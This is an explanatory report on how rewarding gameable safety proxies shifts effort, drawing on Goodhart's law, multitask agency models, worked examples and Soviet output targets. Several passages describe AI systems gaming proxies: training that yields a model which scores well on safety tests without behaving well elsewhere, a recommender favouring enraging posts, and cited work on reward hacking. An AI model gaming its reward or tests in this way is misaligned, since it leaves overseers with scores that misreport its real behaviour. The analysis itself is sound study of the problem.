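# Incentives for safety effort when safety is measured by proxies that can be gamed

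## Why safety is rewarded through substitutes

Safety is hard to observe, so organisations that want it usually reward something easier to count. A construction company tracks reported injuries, a regulator tracks passed inspections, and a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) publishes its model's score on a fixed set of safety tests. These numbers stand in for the real goal, that nobody gets hurt, and they work reasonably well until somebody finds a way to improve them without making anything safer. Economists, sociologists and historians described this problem in central banks, police departments and Soviet factories long before it reached AI developers, and most of the good evidence still comes from those older cases.

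Suppose a construction company pays its site managers a bonus for a low number of reported accidents. A manager can earn it by fixing the scaffolding and stopping work in high wind, or by warning workers that anyone who reports a sprained wrist will not get another contract. If a site has 100 accidents a year and workers report 80 percent of them, head office sees 80. The manager can cut that number to 40 either by halving the accidents or by leaving every hazard in place and frightening workers until they report only 40 percent. Head office pays the same bonus in both cases, but the second site may well be getting more dangerous, because the company can't investigate accidents it doesn't hear about.

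In the economics of incentives, the *principal* is the party who wants a result, here the head office. The *agent* is the party whom the principal rewards for producing the result and who knows more about how it was produced, here the site manager. The *true outcome* is what the principal cares about (injuries avoided), and the *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the principal rewards instead (a low count of reports). *Gaming* is effort that improves the proxy without improving the true outcome. Some gaming, such as threatening workers, may be illegal, but handing the riskiest jobs to a subcontractor, whose injuries go into somebody else's count, is also gaming and may be legal. *Real safety effort* improves the true outcome, whether or not the proxy reflects it. The *strength of reward* is how much the agent gains for each unit of improvement in the proxy.

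### Why nobody pays for safety directly

Paying for harm avoided instead of relying on accident reports is difficult because nobody can count the disasters that did not happen, and when disasters are rare, even a long clean record carries little information. Suppose a careful chemical plant has one chance in 1,000 of a disaster each year and a careless plant has one chance in 100. The careless plant will still get through a decade without a disaster about 90 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. An inspector who starts out thinking a plant is equally likely to be either kind should be only about 52 percent confident that it is the careful one after ten clean years. To reach odds of 20 to 1, she would need roughly 330 clean years. A bonus for avoiding disasters would therefore go to the careless plant nearly as often as to the careful one.

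Delay weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Asbestos causes disease decades after people breathe it in, and by then the manager who saved money on ventilation may have retired and the company may no longer exist. The harm also often falls on people who aren't customers, such as families living downwind of a plant, who can't respond by buying from someone else. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, which helps with ordinary accidents. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for accidents that would bankrupt it.

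Buyers face a similar difficulty, and economists classify goods by whether and when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge *search goods* before purchase and *experience goods* only through use, but they may never learn the quality of *credence goods*, even after using them. A crash helmet has all three kinds of quality. The buyer can check its weight and fit in the shop, and she finds out whether the strap chafes after some weeks of riding. She will probably never learn whether the shell would protect her skull, because most riders never put it to the test. Much of what people mean by safety is a credence quality. The helmet's maker therefore competes on a sticker that certifies a laboratory test, which is a proxy for how well the helmet protects the rider.

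There is also a more general reason, which applies even where harm is frequent and quick to appear. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of when stand-in goals do damage, starts from the observation that value is complex and hard to measure, so people track some simpler part of it. For example, people who care about their health count their steps. Safety is also complex. It covers broken wrists, slow poisoning, near misses, and a tired crew's readiness to stop work, but only broken wrists are regularly recorded in the accident book.

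### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement of what goes wrong when a proxy becomes a target, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by measures of the money supply, and each country picked the measure that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, described the experience as troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). The paper was first given at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) lists it as the source of the first reference to Goodhart's law: an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

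In the first-person retrospective *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law a humorous, throwaway line with only limited empirical observation behind it. The observation was still a good one, because although the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74 would have disturbed any monetary relationship, the breakdown was most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. The retrospective also notes that authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, which can give them a stake in the proxy too, so they may be lenient about manipulation when they notice it.

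Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes. Campbell (2011), the reprint of a paper from the 1970s, proposes two "pessimistic laws". The more decision-makers use a social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. He illustrates both with American police departments that were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Some officers corrupted the indicator, much as a site manager corrupts the accident count, by not recording complaints or by delaying the record until they had solved the crime. This was hard to catch because no independent record of the complaints existed. The pressure also distorted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including,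 one researcher believed, some that he had not committed. Campbell acknowledges that his evidence is mostly anecdotal.

Most people now quote the 1997 wording by the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) describes it as a shorter and more general restatement, in which she followed the writer Keith Hoskin. She was writing about the auditing of British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on research practice, connects the sentence to examination performance. Once everybody expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the grade becomes less useful for telling stronger students from weaker ones, even if nobody cheats.

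The three statements make different claims. Goodhart said only that a statistical relationship tends to collapse. Campbell said that the damage grows as a measure is used more, and that it extends to the underlying activity. Strathern's sentence drops the "tend" and covers every measure, which makes it the easiest to remember and the least careful. Campbell's version is probably the most useful for safety, because when workers learn to hide injuries, safety itself suffers along with the accuracy of the injury count.

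### Four ways for a proxy to fail

All three statements cover several mechanisms without distinguishing them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four, which matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The *regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a regulator scores 500 plants and gives an award to the top ten, but each score is the plant's true safety plus some random error. Some winners will owe their place partly to luck, so the winners' true safety will on average be lower than their scores suggest. If the error varies as much as safety does, and both follow a bell curve, then on average only half of a winner's lead over the average plant is real. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly mild, since the winners are still safer than average.

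An *extremal* failure happens when pressure on the proxy pushes it into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. An airline might find that engines inspected more often fail less, and keep adding inspections until mechanics take engines apart so often that they introduce more faults than they find. The original finding was correct for the range in which the airline had data. The measuring instrument can also fail at extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that may read too low when the wind exceeds what they were built for, which is when a crane operator most needs the reading.

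In the *causal* failure, the principal acts on the proxy and breaks its connection to the goal. For example, plants with tidy maintenance logs may have fewer accidents because careful managers both keep tidy logs and prevent accidents. If a regulator concludes that tidy logs prevent accidents and sends clerks to tidy every plant's logs, the logs improve but the accidents continue, and a tidy log no longer identifies a careful manager.

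The *adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own goals, such as the manager who discourages accident reports. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with a reward the cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In another version, the agent gets no reward but knows what the principal will select on and acts accordingly.

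Only the adversarial failure requires an agent who games the measure. The others can occur even when all of a principal's staff are honest, so catching cheats does not prevent them. The categories also overlap, because an agent who games the measure uses the same weaknesses that cause the other failures. She can exploit noise in the measure or push it to an extreme. The manager in the accident case breaks the causal link between an injury and the report of it.

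### The case for using proxies anyway

If organisations stopped measuring safety, or stopped attaching rewards to the measurements, the agent, who knows more than the principal, would be left to describe her own performance. Head office would have to judge site managers by seniority, by how confident they sound, or by whether their site has had a major accident recently, which the arithmetic above shows is a poor test. An accident count at least gives an outsider something to compare across sites and, with some work, to check.

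Neth quantifies the trade-off with a small model in which the true value is the sum of two goods, x and y. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. For this report, x can be the prevention of injuries that get recorded, and y the prevention of harm that does not. The true value is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A principal who can measure only x, and maximizes it, ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of 4.25.

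Whether the proxy does harm overall depends on where the organisation started. An organisation that began with 3 of each, a total of 6, ends up much worse off. One that began with 2 of each, a total of 4, ends up slightly better off, even though it has lost everything unmeasured. A crude target can therefore help where safety is poor but do harm where safety is already decent. In the model, maximising the true value instead of the proxy would gain about 2.4 units, so better measurement that makes this possible is worthwhile if it uses up less than that gain.

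The model includes neither uncertainty nor an agent who games the proxy, and Neth's general results concern what happens when someone optimizes a proxy as far as possible. A principal who optimizes it moderately may stop while x and y are still rising together. Separate formal models address how an agent who responds to pay shifts effort between measured and unmeasured tasks.

Campbell was pessimistic about indicators but did not want to give up on them. He wanted people to study the ones that seemed relatively immune to distortion, and named the American census and the cost-of-living index. The census is a weak example because, he says, hardly anybody had used it for political decisions until shortly before he wrote, so there had been little reason to corrupt it. The cost-of-living index is a better example because he lists it among the figures already used regularly in decisions. If he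 was right about the index, some institutions can resist the strong tendency toward corruption.

### Who rewards whom in AI

In AI, principal-agent relationships exist at several levels at once. The main pairs are below, with examples of proxies each principal might use.

| Principal | Agent | True outcome | Possible proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | AI developer | No serious harm from the system | Test results and documents that the developer files |
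| Public, including customers | AI developer | A product that works and does not hurt people | Published scores on safety tests |
| Management | Safety team | Dangerous faults found and fixed | Evaluations finished before the launch date |
| AI developer | AI model | The behaviour that the developer intended | The reward function used in training |

The last pair needs some care, because nobody pays a model. Instead, training adjusts the model to raise its score on a reward function, a formula that scores its outputs. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes the comparison while summarising a paper on proxy failure in neuroscience, economics and ecology, which does not itself discuss AI. The paper argues that a proxy comes under pressure when two conditions hold: somebody selects or rewards agents by the proxy, and there are enough ways to raise it that are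 at least partly independent of the goal. Ways that raise only the proxy also tend to take less effort. The newsletter gives the example of a system that recommends social media posts. Developers may train it to maximise the time people spend on the platform, as a stand-in for the quality of the posts. Enraging posts and conspiracy theories can keep people there longer, so training favours them.

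The developer is the agent in two of these pairs and the principal in another, so a failure in one pair can contribute to a failure in the next. Training may produce a model that does well on a safety test without behaving well elsewhere. The developer then has a good score to show the regulator and customers, and little commercial reason to find out what the test missed. Goodhart's monetary authorities were in the same position, with a target to meet and some reason to overlook how they met it.

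## How a reward on one measure moves effort

A developer that publishes a good test score and never asks what the test missed is responding to its rewards in the usual way. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, starts from the observation that people and animals find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often neglecting nearly everything else. A plant manager with a bonus for finishing inspections on time may really do more inspections and spend less time listening to the crew, or she may pretend, by signing off inspections that nobody carried out.

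Kerr advised organisations to align rewards with the behaviour they want. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a later response, argues that much of the accounting literature has since treated measurement and pay as enough to produce that behaviour, and has looked less and less at other ways a company can influence its staff. Kerr's advice also doesn't help a principal who can't measure what she wants, as is usual with safety. She still has to decide how strongly to reward the imperfect measure she has.

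### A task that nobody can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good performance measures and workers who would respond to a bonus. Economic theory at the time could not explain this.

In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, at a personal cost that depends on the whole combination. Her efforts benefit the principal, who sees only measurements that contain random error. The principal pays a fixed wage plus an amount per unit of measured performance, and the agent picks the efforts that leave her best off. The best strength of reward maximizes the *surplus*, which is the benefit of the efforts minus the agent's cost and a charge for the risk that an unpredictable income imposes on her. The fixed wage doesn't affect the surplus because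 it only moves money from one party to the other.

If the tasks don't interfere with one another, each has its own best strength of reward, B/(1 + rcσ²). Here B is the value of one more unit of effort, r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, c is how fast the cost of a further unit of effort climbs, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. When B, r and c all equal 1, the best strength is 0.5 for a variance of 1 and 0.2 for a variance of 4. The reward weakens as the measure gets noisier but never reaches zero, so the formula doesn't explain why some jobs pay a fixed wage.

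When tasks compete for an agent's attention, rewarding one can draw effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to teach the basic skills on the test and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Basic skills are worth teaching, so a teacher who shifts toward them is neglecting one valuable thing for another rather than gaming the test. The article also describes a case of gaming, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating.

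To see how the competition between tasks affects pay, go back to the plant manager. The company can count her inspections exactly, but nobody can measure how well she listens to the crew. She does some listening anyway, without extra pay, up to the point where another hour of it would be a burden. More inspections leave her busier, which makes every hour of listening more of a burden, so she cuts back. Suppose she gives up d hours of listening for each extra hour of inspections. If an hour of inspections is worth B₁ to the company and an hour of listening is worth B₂, the extra inspection hour really brings in only B₁ − dB₂. With an error-free measure, that difference is also the best strength of reward. (In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation d is C₁₂/C₂₂, the amount by which inspection work raises the cost of the next hour of listening, divided by the speed at which that cost rises with listening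 itself.)

Suppose an hour of inspections is worth 1 and an hour of listening is worth 3. If each inspection hour displaces 0.2 hours of listening, the best reward is 0.4. If it displaces a third of an hour, the best reward is zero, and if it displaces half an hour, the best reward is −0.5, so the company would dock the manager's pay for every inspection. A manager who loses nothing by skipping inspections would then do none, so the company may do best to leave inspections out of her pay, even though they are useful and the count of them is perfectly accurate.

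Since the company can't pay for listening, the only financial way to encourage it is to weaken the reward for whatever competes with it. The competing task can also be production, so a bonus per tonne can reduce safety even if the contract doesn't mention safety.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a home renovation to prove the case for a fixed wage. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worthless, and that an hour spent on speed tires the builder as much as an hour spent on care. They also assume that he is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care.

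Under a fixed wage, the builder divides his hours as the homeowner asks. If she adds even a tiny bonus for speed, he has a reason to put every hour into speed and none into care, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for speed makes him ignore the schedule instead. The fixed wage is therefore better than every alternative, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

That a tiny bonus can wreck the whole job is a product of the assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable. In the plant manager's case they aren't, and the best reward declines gradually. Other assumptions matter more for whether the argument carries over to safety:

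- The agent must do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. If she would do none of it, a weak reward protects nothing, and the principal may as well pay for what she can count.
- The unmeasured work must be valuable enough, and the measured work must displace enough of it. When the manager's inspections displaced only 0.2 hours of listening, a positive reward was still right.
- One person must hold both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can split them should give one worker the easily measured tasks and strong rewards, and give the other the hard-to-measure tasks, weak rewards and a somewhat lighter load. They admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can do this, because a production worker can always trade care for speed.

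The algebra also relies on linear pay, which rises by the same amount for each unit of performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown earlier that linear pay is best when the agent adjusts her effort continuously and watches her results as they come in, though the proof needs particular assumptions about her attitude to risk and the shape of the noise. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) gives a different reason for linear pay, which is that it removes a way of gaming. Suppose a manager expects a score of 8 and gets a bonus only at 10. A gamble that yields 6 or 10 with equal probability keeps her average score at 8 but gives her an even chance of the bonus. If she earned the same amount for each point, the gamble would gain her nothing on average. The paper proves that linear pay is the most profitable for the employer when the agent can add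 such risk for free, is indifferent to it, and can't be made to pay money back.

Some business practices fit the multitask theory. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. The franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it, but a salaried manager on a sales bonus might let it run down. In the electronic components industry, Anderson and Schmittlein found that the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. However, researchers had already documented these patterns, and other causes could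 also produce them. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, for example, that deadlines may be rare in home renovation because homeowners keep changing the design.

There is less evidence for the role of noise. Researchers usually test it by checking whether employers offer weaker incentives in more uncertain environments. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reviews research on executives, sharecroppers and franchises that mostly fails to confirm this pattern, and some results show the opposite. These findings are a problem for the single-task formula, but much less of one for the argument about competing tasks, because the builder's fixed wage didn't depend on risk.

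### Distortion and noise

We need a slightly different model for the manager who signs off inspections that never happened, because her effort is worth nothing to the company. The economist George Baker published a theory of such misdirected effort in 1992. His 2002 paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties. A measure has *distortion* when the actions that raise it differ from the actions that raise the true outcome, and it has *risk*, or noise, when it moves for reasons outside the agent's control.

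In a small example of distortion, let s be real safety effort and g be gaming. The value to the principal is s, but she can reward only a score of s + bg, where each unit of gaming adds b points. The agent's cost is ½(s² + g²), so each further unit of either kind of effort costs more than the one before. With a reward of w per point, the agent chooses s and g to maximise w(s + bg) − ½(s² + g²). One more unit of s earns w and costs s, while one more unit of g earns bw and costs g, so the agent chooses s = w and g = bw.

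The surplus is the value minus the agent's cost, or w − ½(1 + b²)w². It is largest when w = 1/(1 + b²), where it equals 1/(2(1 + b²)).

| Points per unit of gaming (b) | Best strength of reward (w) | Real safety effort (s) | Gaming (g) | Score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

The score is 1 in every row, so a principal who has chosen the reward correctly can't tell from the score whether it contains no gaming or is 80 percent gaming. Real safety contributes the same share of the score, 1/(1 + b²), at every strength of reward, so weakening the reward only limits how much effort is wasted. If the principal wrongly believes that b is 0 when it is 2, and sets w at 1, real safety effort rises to 1 and the score to 5, but the agent's cost is 2.5 and the surplus is −1.5. The two parties together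 would have been better off with no reward. The principal usually bears this loss, because she has to offer enough total pay for somebody to take the job.

The best reward is also weaker when the score is noisy. If the score contains random error but cannot be gamed, the best strength in this example is 1/(1 + rσ²). When rσ² equals 4, the best strength is 0.2 and the surplus is 0.1, the same as in the table's last row. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that the cost of manipulation can be specified so that the best reward is the same as with measurement error.

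Noise and distortion need different remedies. If the principal rewards the average of ten independent readings instead of one, the variance falls to a tenth, and the best reward against noise rises from 0.2 to about 0.71. Averaging doesn't reduce distortion, because the agent games all ten readings. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can ignore noise when setting pay, but the agent still games the measure as much as anyone. Noise alone accounts for the regressional kind of Goodhart failure, whereas distortion is something an agent can exploit. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory of distorted measures and competing tasks to AI models.

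### A reward that helps and then harms

In the table's model, real safety effort always equals w, so a stronger reward always increases it, even if wastefully. People who worry about targets usually fear a worse outcome, a decline in safety itself. This can happen only if the agent was already doing some safety work before the reward and gaming interferes with that work.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The agent cares about safety for its own sake and gains s from it on top of any pay. The score is s + 2g, and g can't be negative. Her cost is ½s² + ½g² + 0.6sg, where the last term makes each kind of effort more costly as the other increases. She therefore maximises s + w(s + 2g) − ½s² − ½g² − 0.6sg.

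| Strength of reward (w) | Real safety effort (s) | Gaming (g) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/7 | 1.43 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 3.44 | 7.81 |

Without a reward, the agent works on safety until the burden of another unit matches her own concern, at s = 1. A small reward adds to that concern, so s rises to 1 + w. While w is below 3/7, she doesn't game the measure, because the first unit of gaming would earn 2w but add a larger amount, 0.6s, to the burden of her safety work. In this range the score is completely accurate, and the reward works as its designer hoped.

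Gaming becomes worthwhile for the agent once the reward w exceeds 3/7. Each further unit of w then raises gaming, g, by about 2.19, which adds 1.31 to the burden of the next unit of safety work. The reward adds only 1 to the benefit of that unit, so safety effort, s, falls by 0.31. It drops below its starting value of 1 once w passes 1.8. At w = 2 the agent does less safety work than she did without the reward, but her score is nearly eight times as high.

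At w = 1, real safety is still 25 percent above the starting point, but the burden of the extra effort outweighs its benefit. If the surplus includes both the principal's benefit and the agent's own satisfaction from safety, it is 1.5 without a reward, 1.84 at w = 3/7, and zero at w = 1.

A principal who sees only the score would not know when to stop, because the score keeps rising after real safety starts to fall, and rises fastest then. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a similar rise and fall in software trained on a proxy reward, where training improved behaviour up to a threshold and then made it worse.

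### Costlier gaming, and efforts that help each other

A 20 percent increase in the direct cost of gaming is enough to stop a stronger reward from lowering real safety. Making gaming harder, for instance by having auditors check the records, changes its direct cost from ½g² to ½kg², where k = 1 is the original case. Above the threshold, a stronger reward then lowers real safety only if k is below 1.2, which is the interference (0.6) multiplied by the points per unit of gaming (2). At k = 1.2, real safety stays at 1.43 however strong the reward gets. At k = 4, it keeps rising and reaches 2.64 at w = 2.

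El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw the same distinction in a statistical setting. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely if very large gaps are fairly common. In the example above, the outcome depends on how much effort gaming takes and how much it interferes with honest work, both of which are hard to learn from the score.

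Making gaming harder doesn't justify an unlimited reward, because the agent still wastes effort. Even at k = 4, the reward strength that produces the largest surplus is only 0.5, slightly above the 3/7 at which gaming begins.

Agents also differ in how well they can game. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives every agent two hidden traits, the action she would naturally take and her gaming ability, and the designer sees only the resulting action. In the simpler model without any concern for safety, two plants under the same reward w do the same real safety work. If one can't game (b = 0) and the other can (b = 2), the second scores five times as high, so a regulator who gave the award to the higher scorer would be picking the better gamer.

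Effort that adds nothing to safety directly sometimes makes real safety work easier. A crew that rehearses the exact drill an inspector will watch also learns where the valves are. Replacing the +0.6 in the agent's cost with −0.2 represents this. Real safety effort then rises with the reward instead of falling, from 1.04 without a reward to 2.5 at w = 1 and 3.96 at w = 2. The score still greatly exaggerates the improvement, but the principal has good reason to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion for teachers. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test results gets stronger. This effect depends on one task making the other easier *for the agent*. It does not arise merely because both tasks contribute to the same result for the principal.

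Effort aimed at a score can be useful, and *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) warns against treating all of it as gaming. A student can raise a grade by studying or by cheating. The paper gives the exact conditions under which an evaluator who sees only the resulting features can design a rule that makes agents choose the kind of effort she wants. These conditions depend on what else would raise the same features and how much effort that would take.

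### When the reward weakens the agent's own concern

The argument so far assumes that the agent cares about safety just as much after the principal starts paying for it, but she may come to care less. A worker who warns her colleagues about a loose cable because she feels responsible for them may start to see warnings as something the company pays for, and stop giving them when it doesn't pay. Economists call this *crowding out*. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who enjoy their work enough to do some of it unpaid, but in their model a bonus doesn't change that enjoyment.

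Suppose that introducing the reward, at any strength, cuts the agent's concern in the illustration from 1 to 0.5. A very small reward then lowers real safety effort from 1 to just over 0.5. A stronger reward restores some of that effort, but gaming now begins at w = 0.21 instead of 0.43, because the agent has less safety work for gaming to disrupt. Real safety effort peaks there at 0.71, still below its original level of 1.

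The peak is always 10/7 of whatever concern remains. If the agent keeps at least 70 percent of her original concern, some reward can match or beat having none. If she keeps less, every reward makes safety worse. The 70 percent threshold depends on this example's made-up costs and shouldn't be applied to a real workplace. Without crowding out, only a strong reward did harm, but with it a weak reward can be worse than a moderate one. A principal who tries a small bonus and then withdraws it may also not get the agent's original concern back.

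We need evidence to tell how much concern for safety a given reward destroys, because the algebra doesn't determine it. The amount probably depends on whether workers see the payment as recognition or as control. It also depends on how much concern they had to begin with. An agent who never cared about safety has no concern to lose, so the simpler model applies to her.

### When the relationship continues

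Most principals and agents deal with each other for years, and a good score this year may bring the agent a promotion or a better job later. If a future employer looks at the same score, these career prospects add to the strength of the formal reward and encourage gaming as well as real effort. With b = 2, the best total strength was 0.2. If career prospects are already worth 0.3 per point to the agent, her total reward is too strong before the company has paid any bonus.

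A *ratchet effect* works in the opposite direction. If the principal responds to a good score by raising next year's target, the agent loses part of what she gained, so she puts in less effort. Suppose each extra point this year reduces her pay next year by half of what a point earns. The principal then has to offer 0.4 per point to get the effort that 0.2 would get without the ratchet.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, analyse career concerns and ratchet effects when the performance measure is distorted. They find that the best monetary reward can be higher when ratchet effects are stronger and, more surprisingly, when the measure is more distorted. The single-period rule that a more gameable measure should carry a weaker reward therefore doesn't always hold over several periods. They also find that bureaucratic promotion rules may be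 the best choice. These results are theoretical and depend on how strongly careers and future targets already motivate the agent.

An agent also has more ways to game a measure over time. She can move results between periods, for instance by recording a December injury in January, and Barron and colleagues extend their argument for straight-line pay to this case. She can also learn new ways to game the score. Suppose that in the first year nobody at a plant knows how to game it, so b is 0 and the company correctly sets w at 1. Real safety effort and the score are both 1. A few years later the staff have found a trick that raises b to 2, and the company hasn't changed the reward. In the model without interference, real safety effort is still 1, but the company pays five times as much in bonuses because the score has risen to 5, which looks to head office like a large improvement in safety.

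## What Soviet output targets did to quality

Soviet planners were in much the same position as that head office for decades. By official figures, the country's output in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which tried to correct for exaggeration, put the multiple at 5.8. The two counts define output differently, which may account for part of the gap. But in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, a chapter on the Brezhnev years, Harrison (2002) calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law, because officials used the same figures to control factories and to measure their output.

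Here the planners were the principal, and the directors of factories and farms were the agents. The true outcome was goods that people could use, and the proxy was the percentage of the plan that a director reported fulfilling.

### How a plan became a manager's pay

The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, set the country's priorities, and planners turned them into production quotas for ministries and regions. Ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories and farms. Managers wanted money, promotion and some independence, but nearly all of it depended on reporting that they had met the quota. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) quotes the bonus terms from Joseph Berliner, an economist who published a study of Soviet managers in 1957. A director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and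 in individual cases up to 200 percent.

Suppose a director earns 1,000 rubles a month, plus a bonus of 300 if she meets the plan. She takes home 1,000 at 98 or 99 percent of the plan and 1,300 at 100 percent. A threshold like this makes gambles attractive, as Barron and colleagues' argument for linear pay implies. It also gives a director who is slightly behind on the last day of the month a strong reason to count almost anything as finished.

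The rest of the management team shared in the bonus, so they had little reason to report a director who cheated. Local party officials needed, for the sake of their own careers, to tell Moscow that the factories in their region had met their plans.

### Tons, pairs and rubles

When planners set targets in tons, factories made things heavy. Alec Nove, a historian of the Soviet economy, wrote that as a result, steel sheet and glass were too heavy and paper was too thick, and that a factory that accepted orders for thin steel risked missing its target. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 about heavy chandeliers. A chemical equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models because they were lighter, according to a book on Soviet planning cited on the fact-checking forum Skeptics Stack Exchange.

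Targets that counted units encouraged small products instead. Another book cited there describes a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs for young boys because it could cut more pairs from its allotment of leather, although customers needed men's shoes in a range of sizes. Haulage companies had targets in ton-kilometres, and Nove reports that their lorries made useless journeys.

The best-known example is the story of a nail factory that made tiny nails when planners set its target by number, then enormous ones when they changed the target to weight. Users of a website traced the enormous nail to a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which they date to 1954. In the cartoon, a worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager answers that the important thing is that they have fulfilled the plan. Later retellings differ over how many cranes hold up the nail, and one adds that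 the manager received the Order of Lenin.

In 1957 *Newsweek* published a more detailed story about a factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, that switched from small nails to large ones when its target changed and never made medium ones. Nobody in the discussion found an independent record of the factory. The satirical cartoon of a giant nail came first, so the magazine may have repeated a joke as news, though the cartoonist may equally have exaggerated something that really happened. There is better testimony for the thick steel and heavy chandeliers.

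These stories are also misleading about how most planning worked. Harrison (1998), in *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, explains that planners could use physical units only for a narrow range of products, such as coal, steel and electricity. Soviet industry soon made tens of thousands of different products, and planners could not sensibly total goods as different as tractors and teapots by weight. They therefore set most targets in rubles. To stop factories from meeting these targets by raising prices, they valued output at fixed plan prices, which between 1928 and 1950 were supposedly those of 1926/27.

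Fixed prices didn't solve the problem, because factories kept introducing products that had not existed in 1926. Suppose a factory has to make 100,000 rubles' worth of pumps and the plan price is 100 rubles, so it needs to make 1,000. If it changes the casing, calls the result a new and better model, and persuades the planners to approve a price of 125 rubles, it needs to make only 800. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) describes how factories did this. They reported high costs for new and modified products, planners based the plan prices on those costs, and the factories then made more of those products and fewer of the old ones. Berliner called changes that were of no use to the buyer "simulated" innovation.

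Harrison and Kim estimate the resulting hidden inflation by subtracting the CIA's growth rates from the official ones.

| Branch of industry, 1951–87 | Official growth (percent a year) | CIA estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Chemicals | 10.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Light industry | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Electric power | 8.9 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Fuels | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

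Machinery output grew 46-fold over 36 years at the official rate, but only sevenfold at the CIA's. The two rates for fuels nearly agree. The CIA's methods have their critics, but the pattern is what one would expect if gaming depends on how much a factory can vary its product. A power station, for example, can't introduce new models of its product. Electricity output grew by about 8 percent a year even on the CIA's estimate, so a crude target did accompany real growth where the measure left little out.

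### Reporting goods that did not exist

A director who was short at the end of the month could lie about output, which took less effort than redesigning a pump. Russians called the invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Émigrés had told Western researchers that small lies were normal and large ones were rare because they were dangerous. Harrison checked this against Soviet court and party archives.

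The court records come from a crackdown that followed a secret government decree of July 1946, which ordered prosecutors to stop being lenient about false reports. Between October 1946 and January 1947 they charged 249 people, and the courts convicted 242. Most went to prison and four received death sentences. There were 160 trials by June 1947, and Harrison had summaries of 59. His other records come from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 cases of false reporting, and investigators considered 88 of them proven.

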